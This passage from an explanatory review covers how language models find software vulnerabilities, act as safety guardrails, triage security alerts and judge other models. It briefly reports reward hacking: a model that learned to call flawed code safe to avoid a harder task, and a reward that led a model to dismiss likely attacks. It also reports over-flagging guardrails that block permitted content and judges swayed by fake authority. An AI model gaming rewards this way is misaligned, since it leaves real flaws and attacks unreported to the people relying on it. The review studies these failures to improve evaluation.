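Some of these errors may be due more to the question than to the model. A single function often doesn't contain enough information to judge whether it is secure, because the check that makes it safe, or the later use that makes it dangerous, may be elsewhere in the code.

One of the 64 functions, `disk_seqf_stop` in Linux, frees a block of memory. As Peng and colleagues explain, it leaves behind a pointer to that block, and a later call to the same function may use it. To judge whether the function is safe, a reviewer has to know how the rest of Linux calls it. Sonnet 5 called it safe because of an "accepted kernel convention" that the excerpt did not contain. A careful reviewer with only the excerpt would have said that the answer depended on the calling code.

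Missing context can also cause false alarms. *VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a function that checks whether a file exists and then opens it. The paper's model warned that an attacker could swap the file between the two steps, which is a real danger in many programs. But the function probably handled files in protected system folders, where ordinary users can't make such a swap.

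Memory leaks and similar flaws are especially hard to judge from an excerpt, because another function may release the resource later. The models that Hu and colleagues tested caught 75% of the flaws in which a function failed to release a resource, such as an open file. They also flagged 73% of the safe functions in that category, so their warnings barely distinguished flawed functions from safe ones.

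Lu and colleagues gave models more context, including calling functions, called functions and shared variables, but the models still often named the wrong cause. The researchers also ran an exploratory test of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which can look up further code themselves. With no hint about the flaw, the agents' F1 scores for reasoning were 78% and 81%. Those scores are high, but the paper gives few details of the test.

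### Training on the analysis itself

Li, Yu and Wang (2026) report in *From SFT to RL* that rewarding only correct verdicts misled their model during reinforcement learning, while rewarding it for identifying the correct root cause gave substantial gains.

Li and colleagues also found that a small model's performance depends on how developers obtain the examples of good reasoning used to train it. In one method, a stronger model is given the answer and writes an explanation that fits it. A small model trained on these explanations invented flaw types and reference numbers that had nothing to do with the code. In the other method, the stronger model works without the answer, and a judge keeps only explanations that give the right cause. Training on these explanations roughly tripled how often the small model was right about both versions of a function.

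Nie and colleagues used a similar approach to train VulnLLM-R, a distilled reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. They asked DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to analyse each piece of code eight times and kept the shortest reasoning that led to the correct answer. When every attempt failed, they added written guidance for that type of flaw and tried again. They then compared the model with a version that they trained to answer directly. These F1 scores cover verdicts and flaw types but not root causes:

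| Test code | Trained to reason | Trained to answer directly |
|---|---|---|
| Python, all flaw types | 72% | 80% |
| Python, flaw types not in training | 72% | 50% |
| C, all flaw types | 74% | 78% |
| C, flaw types not in training | 78% | 68% |
| Java, a language not in training | 87% | 73% |

The direct version did better on the full Python and C tests, which mostly covered types of flaw it had trained on. It did much worse on unfamiliar flaws and on Java. This would make sense if it had mainly learned what familiar flaws look like, while the reasoning version had learned something more general.

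*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) found a similar trade-off with altered code. Models trained without written reasoning lost 3.9 to 7.2 points of F1 when the code changed, while most of those trained with it lost about one point or less. But the models trained with reasoning nearly always had lower scores overall. A test that uses only familiar code could therefore favour the model that relies more on surface patterns.

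Nie and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct verdict and flaw type. The model got worse and labelled flawed code as safe more often. They suspect that it learned to avoid the harder task of naming a specific flaw.

Lu and colleagues rewarded the analysis more directly. Their method, DAGVUL, makes a model build its explanation from facts copied from the code, inferences, and a conclusion that the code is flawed or safe. The model must cite the earlier steps behind each inference. It first learned this format from about 8,000 examples, and then the researchers trained it with reinforcement learning. The reward depended on whether every line of reasoning reached a conclusion and whether a second model judged the final explanation correct.

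They tested the method on 114 pieces of real code, half of them flawed. These are some of the F1 scores for reasoning:

| Model and method | No hint | Flaw type named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to reason in steps | 65.7% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning with ordinary steps | 58.1% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, DAGVUL | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, best of four prompting methods | 74.6% | 76.1% |

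DAGVUL brought a small model close to a much larger commercial one. The reward for a correct explanation was not enough by itself, since reinforcement learning with ordinary steps used the same reward and did worse. Asking for linked steps without training the model to write them was not enough either, as Qwen3-8B scored only 60.4% that way when given no hint.

With no hint, 92% of the flaws the trained model reported were real and correctly explained, but it found only 58% of the flaws in the test. Someone who needs reliable reports might accept that balance, but the model misses too many flaws to show that code is safe. The links between steps make an explanation easier to check, although the experiment did not test whether changing a step would change the verdict.

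## How do models with unreliable written analysis find real security flaws?

In 2026, language models found thousands of real flaws in widely used software, even though they often name the wrong cause on benchmarks and flag code that programmers have already repaired. Both can be true because mistakes have different effects on benchmarks and in discovery systems. On a benchmark, a model usually gives one verdict on each piece of code, and every wrong verdict lowers its score. A discovery system can make hundreds of attempts and discard every suspected flaw that fails a test, so a bad analysis only wastes time and money.

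### Propose, run, discard, repeat

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the system that Anthropic used. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model, in a short prompt, to find a vulnerability. The model then worked in a loop:

1. It read the code and proposed a flaw.
2. It ran the program to see whether the flaw was real.
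3. If the test failed, it revised or dropped the idea and tried again.
4. It finished by stating that it had found nothing, or by writing a report with an input that demonstrated the flaw.

Many copies of the model worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and worth attention.

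The test is most reliable for memory errors, because a tool called Address Sanitizer detects when a running program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Anthropic had earlier reported 112 flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 found to Mozilla, the developer of the Firefox browser, and all of them were real.

The C function with the faulty length check shows why the loop can work even when the written analysis is weak. Suppose a model writes only that the function "may overflow" and tests a length of 100. The check rejects that length, so no error occurs. If the model then tries −1, AddressSanitizer reports an error, and the model has found a real flaw despite its vague explanation. On the repaired function, no length causes an error, so the model never confirms the same suspicion.

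Mozilla's experience supports this account. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that early audits in which models such as GPT-4 only read the code raised too many false alarms to be practical. Systems that wrote and ran their own tests "completely changed this", although the models had also improved. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, Mozilla's Brian Grinstead said this way of filtering out false alarms is very reliable "so long as you have a clearly defined success condition".

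### One flaw, a hundred runs

An experiment from May 2025 shows what happens when a model makes many attempts but can't run any tests. The security researcher Sean Heelan had found a use-after-free flaw by hand in ksmbd, the part of Linux that shares files over a network. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, describes giving the relevant code to OpenAI's o3 a hundred times to see how often it would find the same flaw. (A CVE number identifies a publicly disclosed flaw.)

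Heelan narrowed the search by giving the model about 3,300 lines of code, covering one command and the functions used to handle it. Heelan prompted it to look for use-after-free flaws and to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. Heelan also tested two Claude models, and then gave o3 the code for all the commands at once.

| Model | Lines of code | Runs that found the known flaw |
|---|---|---|
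| o3 | 3,300 | 8 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3,300 | 3 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3,300 | 0 of 100 |
| o3 | 12,000 | 1 of 100 |

The gap between o3 and Sonnet 3.7 could be due to chance. On the shorter code, o3 wrongly concluded in 66 runs that there was no flaw, and Heelan counted 28 false reports. These figures add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report. The share of reports that were true was therefore about

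8 / (8 + 28) ≈ 22%

Someone who ran o3 once would probably have missed the flaw. At 8% per run, the chance of finding it at least once rises to 57% in 10 runs and 92% in 30. But at the rates Heelan observed, 30 runs would produce two or three true reports and about eight false ones. Heelan had no test to reject the false ones, so sorting the reports meant reading them.

Given 12,000 lines of code, o3 found the known flaw only once, but one of its reports described a similar flaw that Heelan hadn't known about. In this second flaw, ksmbd frees a record when one connection logs out, even though another connection may still be using it. Heelan estimated the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50, so roughly 2% of the reports were useful.

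The new report traced how two connections could share the record, so it was more than a lucky guess. Heelan also learned from it that a repair proposed for the first flaw was inadequate. He then reread o3's earlier reports and found that some had also treated the repair as adequate, while others had recognised the problem. On its best runs, o3 analysed this point better than an expert had, but on most runs it missed the flaw.

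### What curl's maintainers received

When the person who submits a report doesn't test it, the software's maintainers have to. This happened to curl, a program and code library that transfers data on billions of devices. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes a flood of junk reports in 2025 and early 2026, which he calls "AI slop". Because of these reports, the project closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026 and stopped offering money for reports of flaws.

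Some AI-assisted reports were already good. In August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team reported a real vulnerability. Soon afterwards, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent more than 200 possible problems, mostly found with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath. The curl team made about 50 fixes based on that first list.

By April 2026, Stenberg no longer considered junk reports a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all showed signs of AI use. About 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, matching or slightly exceeding the rate before AI-written reports became common. In a later post, *ignore the slop*, Stenberg adds that reports now often include good reproducers (tests that trigger the problem). Better models and better testing probably helped, but closing the bounty may also have discouraged people who submitted junk for money. However, Stenberg reported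 another misleading AI-written submission in August.

The remaining difficulty was deciding which problems were vulnerabilities. In May, someone with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's code. Stenberg writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, classed another as an ordinary bug, and judged the other three to be false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described.

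A larger batch arrived in November from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source software. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the team reached these verdicts on its 45 claimed vulnerabilities:

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The project had recently raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities, which explains part of the gap. Each report came with a reproducer, but a reproducer can only show that the program misbehaves, so someone still has to decide whether an attacker could benefit. In the one report that was completely wrong, the proposed change would have created the vulnerability that the report described.

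### The largest counts of 2026

Anthropic publishes running totals for the flaws that its models find in open-source software. These were the figures on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms judged real | 6,009 |
| Findings that maintainers received | 5,087 |
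| Findings that maintainers are known to have patched | 629 |

The outside firms try to reproduce each flaw, assess its severity and write the report for the maintainers. They rejected 367 of the candidates they reviewed, or 5.8%. Anthropic's totals exclude the failed ideas that the models dropped during the loop, so this rate doesn't measure how often the models' analyses were right.

The rate may also be worse among the 31,590 candidates that the firms had not reviewed, because Anthropic prioritises findings that look serious. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* cites the software company Echo's warning that the reviewed candidates in earlier figures were unlikely to be a random sample. "Real" also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Maintainers received 3,225 of the findings without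 an outside review. Anthropic says that human review limits how quickly it can report flaws.

Finding a single flaw can take many runs. Carlini and colleagues ran their system about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The code checked one end of a range but not the other, much like the C function. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

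For Firefox 150, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had identified, and rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws from all sources in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, so even a well-automated search left a lot of human work.

AI agents were discovering security flaws without human help before these models appeared. *SoK*, a review of published evidence by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), found that agents had discovered, confirmed and patched real flaws without human intervention by October 2025. Within months, models that anyone can download could discover and confirm flaws with similar independence.

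### Judgements without a decisive test

A crash can prove that code has a flaw, but code that doesn't crash may still be unsafe. Lbath and colleagues rate each system by the share of its reports that are correct, partly because nobody knows how many flaws it misses in real software.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a piece of code contains a certain flaw, and that the model would find the flaw in 8% of runs if it is there. If 30 runs find nothing, the chance that the flaw is there falls to about 8%. But if the model never recognises that kind of flaw, the chance stays at 50% however many runs find nothing. A user who sees only that the runs found nothing can't tell which case applies.

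*Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) shows that a search can find many bugs and still miss others. It compared two ways of finding bugs in 11 web applications. In one, a model looked for bugs directly and found 1,824 that could be reproduced. In the other, the model prepared the code for symbolic execution, a technique that analyses whole ranges of inputs instead of trying one value at a time. That method found only 221 reproducible bugs, but the direct search had missed a third of them. Most of the missed bugs involved unusual input values, like the −1 in the C function.

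Severity is also hard to test, because it depends on how people use the software and what access an attacker already has. Three comparisons give quite different pictures of how well Mythos Preview judges it:

- Carlini and colleagues report that expert contractors gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports.
- In May 2026, Anthropic reported that human reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be both real and that serious.
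- Help Net Security describes 27 published flaws for which independent scores and maintainers' assessments were available. The model's rating differed for 14 of them and was too high for 13. Only one of its eight "critical" ratings held up.

The samples differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the last two suggest that the model tends to exaggerate severity. It rated one flaw in Temporal Server as critical, while the maintainers rated it low because an attacker would need to already have a privileged internal credential. Stenberg also finds AI tools poor at judging severity, but says the same of human reporters.

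Mozilla avoids part of this problem by rating certain memory errors as high severity based on what Address Sanitizer detects, without establishing whether an attacker could exploit them. This rule makes the ratings easier to check and less likely to understate a danger, but it may overstate others.

A repair also needs its own tests, because a model can demonstrate a flaw and still misunderstand how to fix it. *Project Glasswing* (2026), by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes letting a model write patches. A few fixed the original flaw but broke something else the code depended on.

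Other flaws produce no obvious error. A website that shows one customer another's records may otherwise run perfectly, and a test can catch the mistake only if someone has specified who may see what. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because these are easy to verify, so the most impressive accuracy figures come largely from the flaws that best suit the loop.

### What the model, tools and review each contribute

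The clearest way to measure a component's contribution is to remove it and run the system again. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) did this with a system that combines models with fuzzing, which is running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find crashes. The test contained 40 flaws, including 12 hard ones.

| Version | Flaws found | Hard flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 36 | 9 |
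| Without tools that run and observe the program | 28 | 1 |
| Background fuzzing without the model-guided search | 19 | 0 |

Without the tools, the system found eight fewer flaws overall and eight fewer of the hard ones. The models no longer got feedback from the running program showing whether their inputs had reached the code they had flagged. But fuzzing without the models' guidance found no hard flaws, so finding those took both the guidance and the feedback. The exact differences are partly due to luck, since some reduced versions found flaws that the complete system missed.

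Removing a verifier, which checks suspected flaws, lowered the total from 36 to 30. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) tested a similar stage on deliberately vulnerable systems. The median share of true reports per run was 47% when a second model checked the findings and fixed rules enforced its verdicts, compared with 35% without this stage. A further experiment showed that the second model removed the false reports, while the fixed rules removed none by themselves. The improvement is useful, but more than half of the reports in a typical run were still false. A second model's opinion is a much weaker check than a test that reliably detects the error.

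Cloudflare found that review works better when the second model has a different prompt and is asked only to disprove the finding. Cloudflare also asks separately whether the code has a flaw and whether an attacker can reach it. It warns that a model searching without such checks will report bugs "whether the code has any or not".

Repeated attempts help most when something can identify the successful ones. Nie and colleagues built an agent that retrieved related code before their small VulnLLM-R model made each judgement. The agent found 15 previously unknown flaws in five software projects. But when they tested the model's verdicts separately, they found no need for longer reasoning or repeated sampling.

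Better models also improve results when the rest of the system stays the same. Carlini and colleagues ran three models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two least serious categories, while Mythos Preview produced 595. Cloudflare also saw an improvement with Mythos Preview, although other leading models in its system found many of the same bugs. The main weakness of those models was that they often described an interesting bug without showing whether an attacker could use it.

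Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems in curl than earlier AI tools had. But those tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes, so fewer easy flaws remained.

Even a good test can only confirm a flaw that the model looks for. The agent that Zhu and colleagues studied could also check for crashes, yet it missed many flaws in reorganised code. Tests and repeated attempts can make up for many wrong analyses, but the model must still produce a good enough lead at least once.

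## Does reasoning make a model a better judge of harm and threats?

A crash can confirm a memory error, but no similar test shows whether a request is harmful, whether an alert is a real attack or what a threat report implies. People who use a model for these judgements have to rely on its error rates, and reasoning can improve one rate while making another worse. On safety tests, reasoning has raised accuracy slightly or not at all, and models that reasoned caught far less harm when false alarms had to be rare.

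### Why rare harm makes false alarms matter

Three numbers determine how far to trust a judge's flags. The detection rate, d, is the share of harmful items that the judge flags. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. The base rate, b, is the share of all items that are harmful. The share of flags that are correct is the judge's precision:

precision = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

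Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful, so b = 0.001, and two judges each read a million messages.

| | Sensitive judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful messages flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Flags that are correct | About 8% | About 38% |

The sensitive judge misses 100 harmful messages, compared with 400 for the strict judge. But because harmless messages are so much more common than harmful ones, more than nine in ten of the sensitive judge's flags are false alarms. More than a third of the strict judge's flags are correct.

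A typical accuracy score does not show this choice. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, the sensitive judge would score 94.5% and the strict one about 80%.

### Accuracy can rise while detection falls

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, compared the same models with and without reasoning on two tasks. In one, the models judged whether a user's request or a chatbot's response was unsafe. In the other, they judged whether an answer contained hallucinations, meaning claims that a supplied text did not support.

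For each item, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to the verdict "Unsafe" instead of "Safe", after it had either finished or skipped its reasoning. Normally, a probability above 50% counts as a flag. The team raised this threshold until the model wrongly flagged at most 1% of safe items, then measured how many unsafe items it still caught. These are the average results for safety:

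| Model | Accuracy, reasoning off → on | Detection at 1% false positives, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, trained on safety examples | 76.9% → 80.6% | 40.0% → 13.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4% → 80.6% | 31.7% → 8.1% |
| K2-Think | 81.7% → 82.4% | 39.8% → 16.1% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 81.9% → 80.2% | 39.9% → 22.3% |

With reasoning, only the Llama model became clearly more accurate, but all four models caught much less harm at the strict limit on false positives. At a limit of 0.1%, reasoning cut the Llama model's detection rate from 19.8% to 3.7%. The figures at 0.1% are less reliable, because a test set with fewer than 1,000 safe items allows no false positives at that limit.

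The normal threshold would be impractical for most services. At that threshold, the Llama model with reasoning on caught 76.9% of unsafe items but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, the model would raise about 200 false alarms for every correct flag.

Chegini and colleagues attribute the drop in detection to overconfidence. Without reasoning, the Llama model gave many items a middling probability, and its mistakes were often among those items. With reasoning, it gave most items a probability below 10% or above 90%, including many that it misjudged. In one example, a model gave a safe request a 9% chance of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and a 99% chance by the end.

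Confident mistakes do more harm when a service can accept few false alarms. Suppose a service handles 10,000 safe messages and can accept at most 100 false alarms. If the model rates 300 of those messages as 99% likely to be unsafe, the service has to set its threshold above 99%, and it will miss any harmful message the model also rated at 99%. If the model had rated the 300 safe messages at 60% instead, a threshold of 80% would have flagged those harmful messages without flagging the safe ones.

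The researchers also averaged the probabilities over many false positives and found that the average rose steadily during the reasoning. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had selected items that ended with a high probability. The clustering of probabilities near 0% and 100% supports their explanation better. The probabilities may cluster there because the reasoning usually reaches a conclusion before the verdict, so the verdict's probability partly measures whether the model will repeat that conclusion.

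The paper's results also suggest why the Llama model's accuracy rose. Reasoning put more items on the correct side of the 50% threshold, even though it made the model slightly worse at telling unsafe items from safe ones (its AUC fell from 0.884 to 0.855). The AUC for safety also fell in the other three models.

Reasoning was more useful for detecting hallucinations, where a model can compare each claim with the supplied text. It raised the three reasoning models' accuracy by 3 to 4 points, as well as their AUC. At a 1% false positive rate, however, reasoning hardly changed K2-Think's detection rate and lowered the other two models' rates by 13 and 16 points.

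Chegini and colleagues' tables contain exceptions to the trade-off, which they write holds across all models and datasets. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's detection rate at the strict limit from 26.6% to 70.6%. The model made few false positives on this set even at the normal threshold, so it had few confident mistakes to exclude.

The team tried three remedies:

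- **Asking for more certainty.** Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its detection rate on one safety set from 21.5% to 40.1%. Models with reasoning still did worse overall than models without it.
- **Asking the model to state its confidence.** This worked badly. At 1% false positives, QwQ-32B's stated confidence identified 15.5% of unsafe items with reasoning and 10.0% without, and on several datasets it identified none.
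- **Averaging the scores from both modes.** For QwQ-32B's hallucination judgements, the average generally matched or beat the better mode. On CovidQA, it reached a detection rate of 79.2%. The cost is that the model has to judge everything twice.

These experiments used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in the newest commercial models. Anyone can repeat the test on a newer model if its output probabilities are available, by setting an acceptable false-positive rate and comparing detection rates with reasoning on and off.

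### Judging against a written policy

Many services use a guardrail, a model that screens requests and responses for harmful content. Older guardrails are trained on a fixed list of prohibited categories, but newer ones can take a policy as input with each request or response, so the service can change its rules without retraining.

Suppose an online marketplace bans weapons but allows kitchen knives, and a seller lists a chef's knife. A guardrail that reacts to the word "knife" will block the listing, while one that analyses the policy will apply the exception. Written reasoning could help because the model has to connect a particular clause to a particular item.

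The measured gains from reasoning are modest. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports that guardrail models with reasoning did 3–4% better than those without it on tests with custom policies. The advantage was clearer when the policies differed more from the models' existing categories. The paper suggests training one model to work with or without reasoning, then turning reasoning off for familiar rules and on for new ones.

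OpenAI has released two guardrails of this kind for anyone to download. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for subjects too nuanced for smaller classifiers, for risks with too few examples to train a classifier, and for cases where explainable labels matter more than speed. TechInformed reports that they beat OpenAI's larger gpt-5-thinking model on an internal test with several policies, but that classifiers trained on large sets of labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks.

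The main drawback of reasoning is that it is slow. In tests for *LPG* (2026), guardrails that wrote out their reasoning ran more than ten times slower, which the paper describes as too slow for moderating live conversations. One response is to reason only when it seems useful. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion parameters that chooses whether to reason about each policy. It scored 88.2 on a test with new policies, while a model with 26 billion parameters scored 88.8.

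Another response is to leave the reasoning unwritten. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a guardrail trained to compress a larger model's comparison of safe and unsafe readings of a request into internal numbers. The guardrail ran 19.4 times faster than the larger model and classified requests better in most settings, so the gain from reasoning does not always require written steps.

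When someone asks for an explanation, this guardrail turns its internal numbers back into text. Islam and colleagues found that the text closely resembled the larger model's reasoning. The resemblance makes the explanation readable, but it doesn't establish that the explanation describes what produced the guardrail's verdict.

Written explanations have a similar weakness. *ConsisGuard* (2026) argues that a guardrail's explanation should apply the policy correctly and that its decision should follow from that explanation. A model could correctly explain that the policy allows kitchen knives and still block the listing.

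Policy test results also don't show how a guardrail performs when harm is rare. Chegini and colleagues used data from GuardReasoner, a guardrail with strong average scores, to train the Llama model whose detection rate fell from 40.0% to 13.8%.

### Malware and threat reports

Security analysts often have to work out what a program did or what an attacker is likely to do next. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tested models on two such tasks. For the first, the team ran malicious software in an isolated environment and wrote 609 questions about the resulting logs. For the second, models answered 588 questions about 45 published threat reports, including questions about which industry an attacker was targeting.

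Each question could have several correct options, and a model scored only if it chose all of them and no others. Models answered 23–34% of the malware questions correctly, and 43–53% of the threat-report questions when they saw the reports as images. Supplying the reports as text raised the threat-report scores by 5 to 10 points. Random guessing would have scored less than 5% on either task.

The scoring makes the models look weaker than they were on individual options. If a model judged each of nine options correctly 88% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get the whole question right about 32% of the time (0.88⁹). For an analyst, though, one wrong item in a list of findings can matter as much as a wrong answer.

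Deason and colleagues expected reasoning-trained models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to do much better than other models on security tasks, as they do in mathematics and programming, but found no comparable improvement. The team suggests that developers had not trained these models to reason about security, and that training on security data might help.

Other explanations are possible. The benchmark compared different models rather than the same model with and without reasoning, so differences in size or knowledge could have hidden a benefit from reasoning. The questions may also depend more on knowing what a log entry means than on making many inferences. In that case, reasoning would help less than it does with calculations. Sprague and colleagues found a similar pattern when they prompted models to work step by step.

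A later test, ExCyTIn-Bench, did vary the reasoning effort of a single model. In it, an agent searches security logs to answer questions about an attack. Microsoft (2025) reports that GPT-5 had the highest average score, 56.2%, at high reasoning effort, and that lower settings reduced its performance by nearly 19%. Reasoning may therefore help more with an investigation than with questions about a finished report. But the agent may also have run more searches at higher effort, which could explain some of the difference.

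*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on tasks for junior security analysts, including 25 incidents to investigate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did significantly better than earlier models, especially on the more complex tasks, but both still had much room for improvement.

Models still have trouble working out how far an attack has gone. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 216 collections of logs from known attacks. For each collection, the model had to decide whether the logs showed preparation, execution or a result, or too little to tell. The best model was right 44.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

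One of the paper's examples shows why this is hard. A web server's log contains a request with the command `cat /etc/passwd`, which would display a list of user accounts, and the server reports success. This shows only that the server accepted the request. To confirm that the attack succeeded, an analyst also needs a system log showing that the command ran and network traffic showing that the list came back. The paper reports that even models that chose the correct stage sometimes gave flawed reasons.

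### Deciding which alerts to close

Companies' monitoring systems raise far more alerts than analysts can investigate, so someone has to decide which ones to close. A false alarm wastes an analyst's time, but an attack that a model dismisses may never be investigated.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this in a simulated company network. An automated system combined signals into alerts, and Gemini 4, at low reasoning effort, then decided which to close. The model cut false alarms from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the automated system had detected. The share of alerts that were real rose from 57% to 88%, so an analyst who saw only the remaining alerts would think the model was working well.

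Canale then built a system that combined signals better and limited which alerts the model could close. The riskiest alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if it was at least 90% confident that they were harmless. In three simulations, false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and the model dismissed none of the 127 detected attacks. In three new simulations, it dismissed 4 of 128.

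More training did not reliably make a model more careful. Canale trained a small model with reinforcement learning, using these rewards for its two main choices:

| | Alert is an attack | Alert is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Close it | −1 | +1 |
| Send it to an analyst | +0.5 | 0 |

If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing it earns an average reward of (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, and sending it to an analyst earns 0.5p. Closing therefore earns a higher average reward whenever p is below 0.4. A model that maximised this reward would close an alert that had a 39% chance of being an attack.

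Before reinforcement learning, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts for types of attack missing from its training. Afterwards, it wrongly closed 43–86% of them across six runs. Canale thinks the reward is a plausible cause but could not confirm it. Whatever the cause, security training can improve results on familiar attacks and make a model less safe on new ones.

Asking a model to reason more can also make it a worse judge. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, a model without built-in reasoning, 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack on a test network and let it search the surrounding logs before deciding. They compared five methods, ranging from a few searches followed by a direct verdict to repeated investigations and self-review.

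The direct method did best, although it missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. A method that made the model write and answer checking questions missed 70.2% and used more than six times as many tokens as the direct method. Its review stage corrected 25 wrong verdicts but changed 132 right ones to wrong. In another method, self-review corrected 16 wrong verdicts and changed 79 right ones to wrong.

The models also treated a lack of search results as evidence of safety, although an empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. With one method, GPT-4.1 dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something.

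Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system in which one copy of the model proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first's private reasoning, and a third decides or requests more evidence. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it to an analyst. It missed only 3.1% of attack alerts.

That is a large improvement, but the researchers tested the system on the same alerts that had revealed the failures guiding its design. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning, and attacks made up an unusually high share of the alerts, at 18%. About 95% of the alerts that the system passed on were real attacks, and its false-positive rate was about 1.2%. With the same error rates and one attack per 1,000 alerts, only about 8% of the alerts it passed on would be real attacks.

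### Judging other models' answers

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, because people are too slow and expensive to read them all. Such judges have known biases. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes how to test for them by changing something that should not matter:

| Bias | What the experimenter changes |
|---|---|
| Position | The order of the answers |
| Length | One answer becomes longer |
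| Bandwagon | The prompt states that most people prefer one answer |
| Authority | An answer gains a fake web address, quotation or book reference |

Reasoning seems to reduce some of these biases. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared judges with and without a reasoning step and concluded that reasoning helped them focus on content rather than features such as length and order. But reasoning-trained judges still need protection from bias, and *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tests ways to provide it. One is a prompt instructing the judge to check claims of authority and ignore majority opinion. Another is a prompt instructing it to look for biases in its own reasoning, which could help when nobody knows in advance which biases will appear.

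Judges can also credit text that has only the form of reasoning.

Swapping the order of two answers tests whether a judge is consistent, but a judge that always prefers the worse answer would also pass. Comparing the judge's decisions with those of experts is a better test of whether it is correct. In the vulnerability study by Lu and colleagues, experts upheld most of the decisions they checked from GPT-5, a reasoning-trained judge. That agreement doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed, because a judge may do well for other reasons.

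The alert experiment suggests one such reason. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own verdicts, it introduced more errors than it corrected. When a separate copy judged a proposed verdict alongside a challenge to it, it corrected 31 wrong verdicts and reversed no right ones. Both reviews used the same model, so the improvement came from how Tsegai and colleagues organised the review and the evidence, not from more reasoning training.

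## How can an evaluation tell a sound security judgement from a lucky one?

A model can reach the right verdict on vulnerable code by flagging almost everything. To find out whether the model analysed the code, an evaluator also has to test it on the repaired version, score its explanation of the flaw, and repeat the test with reworded code and fresh runs.

### One hundred pairs

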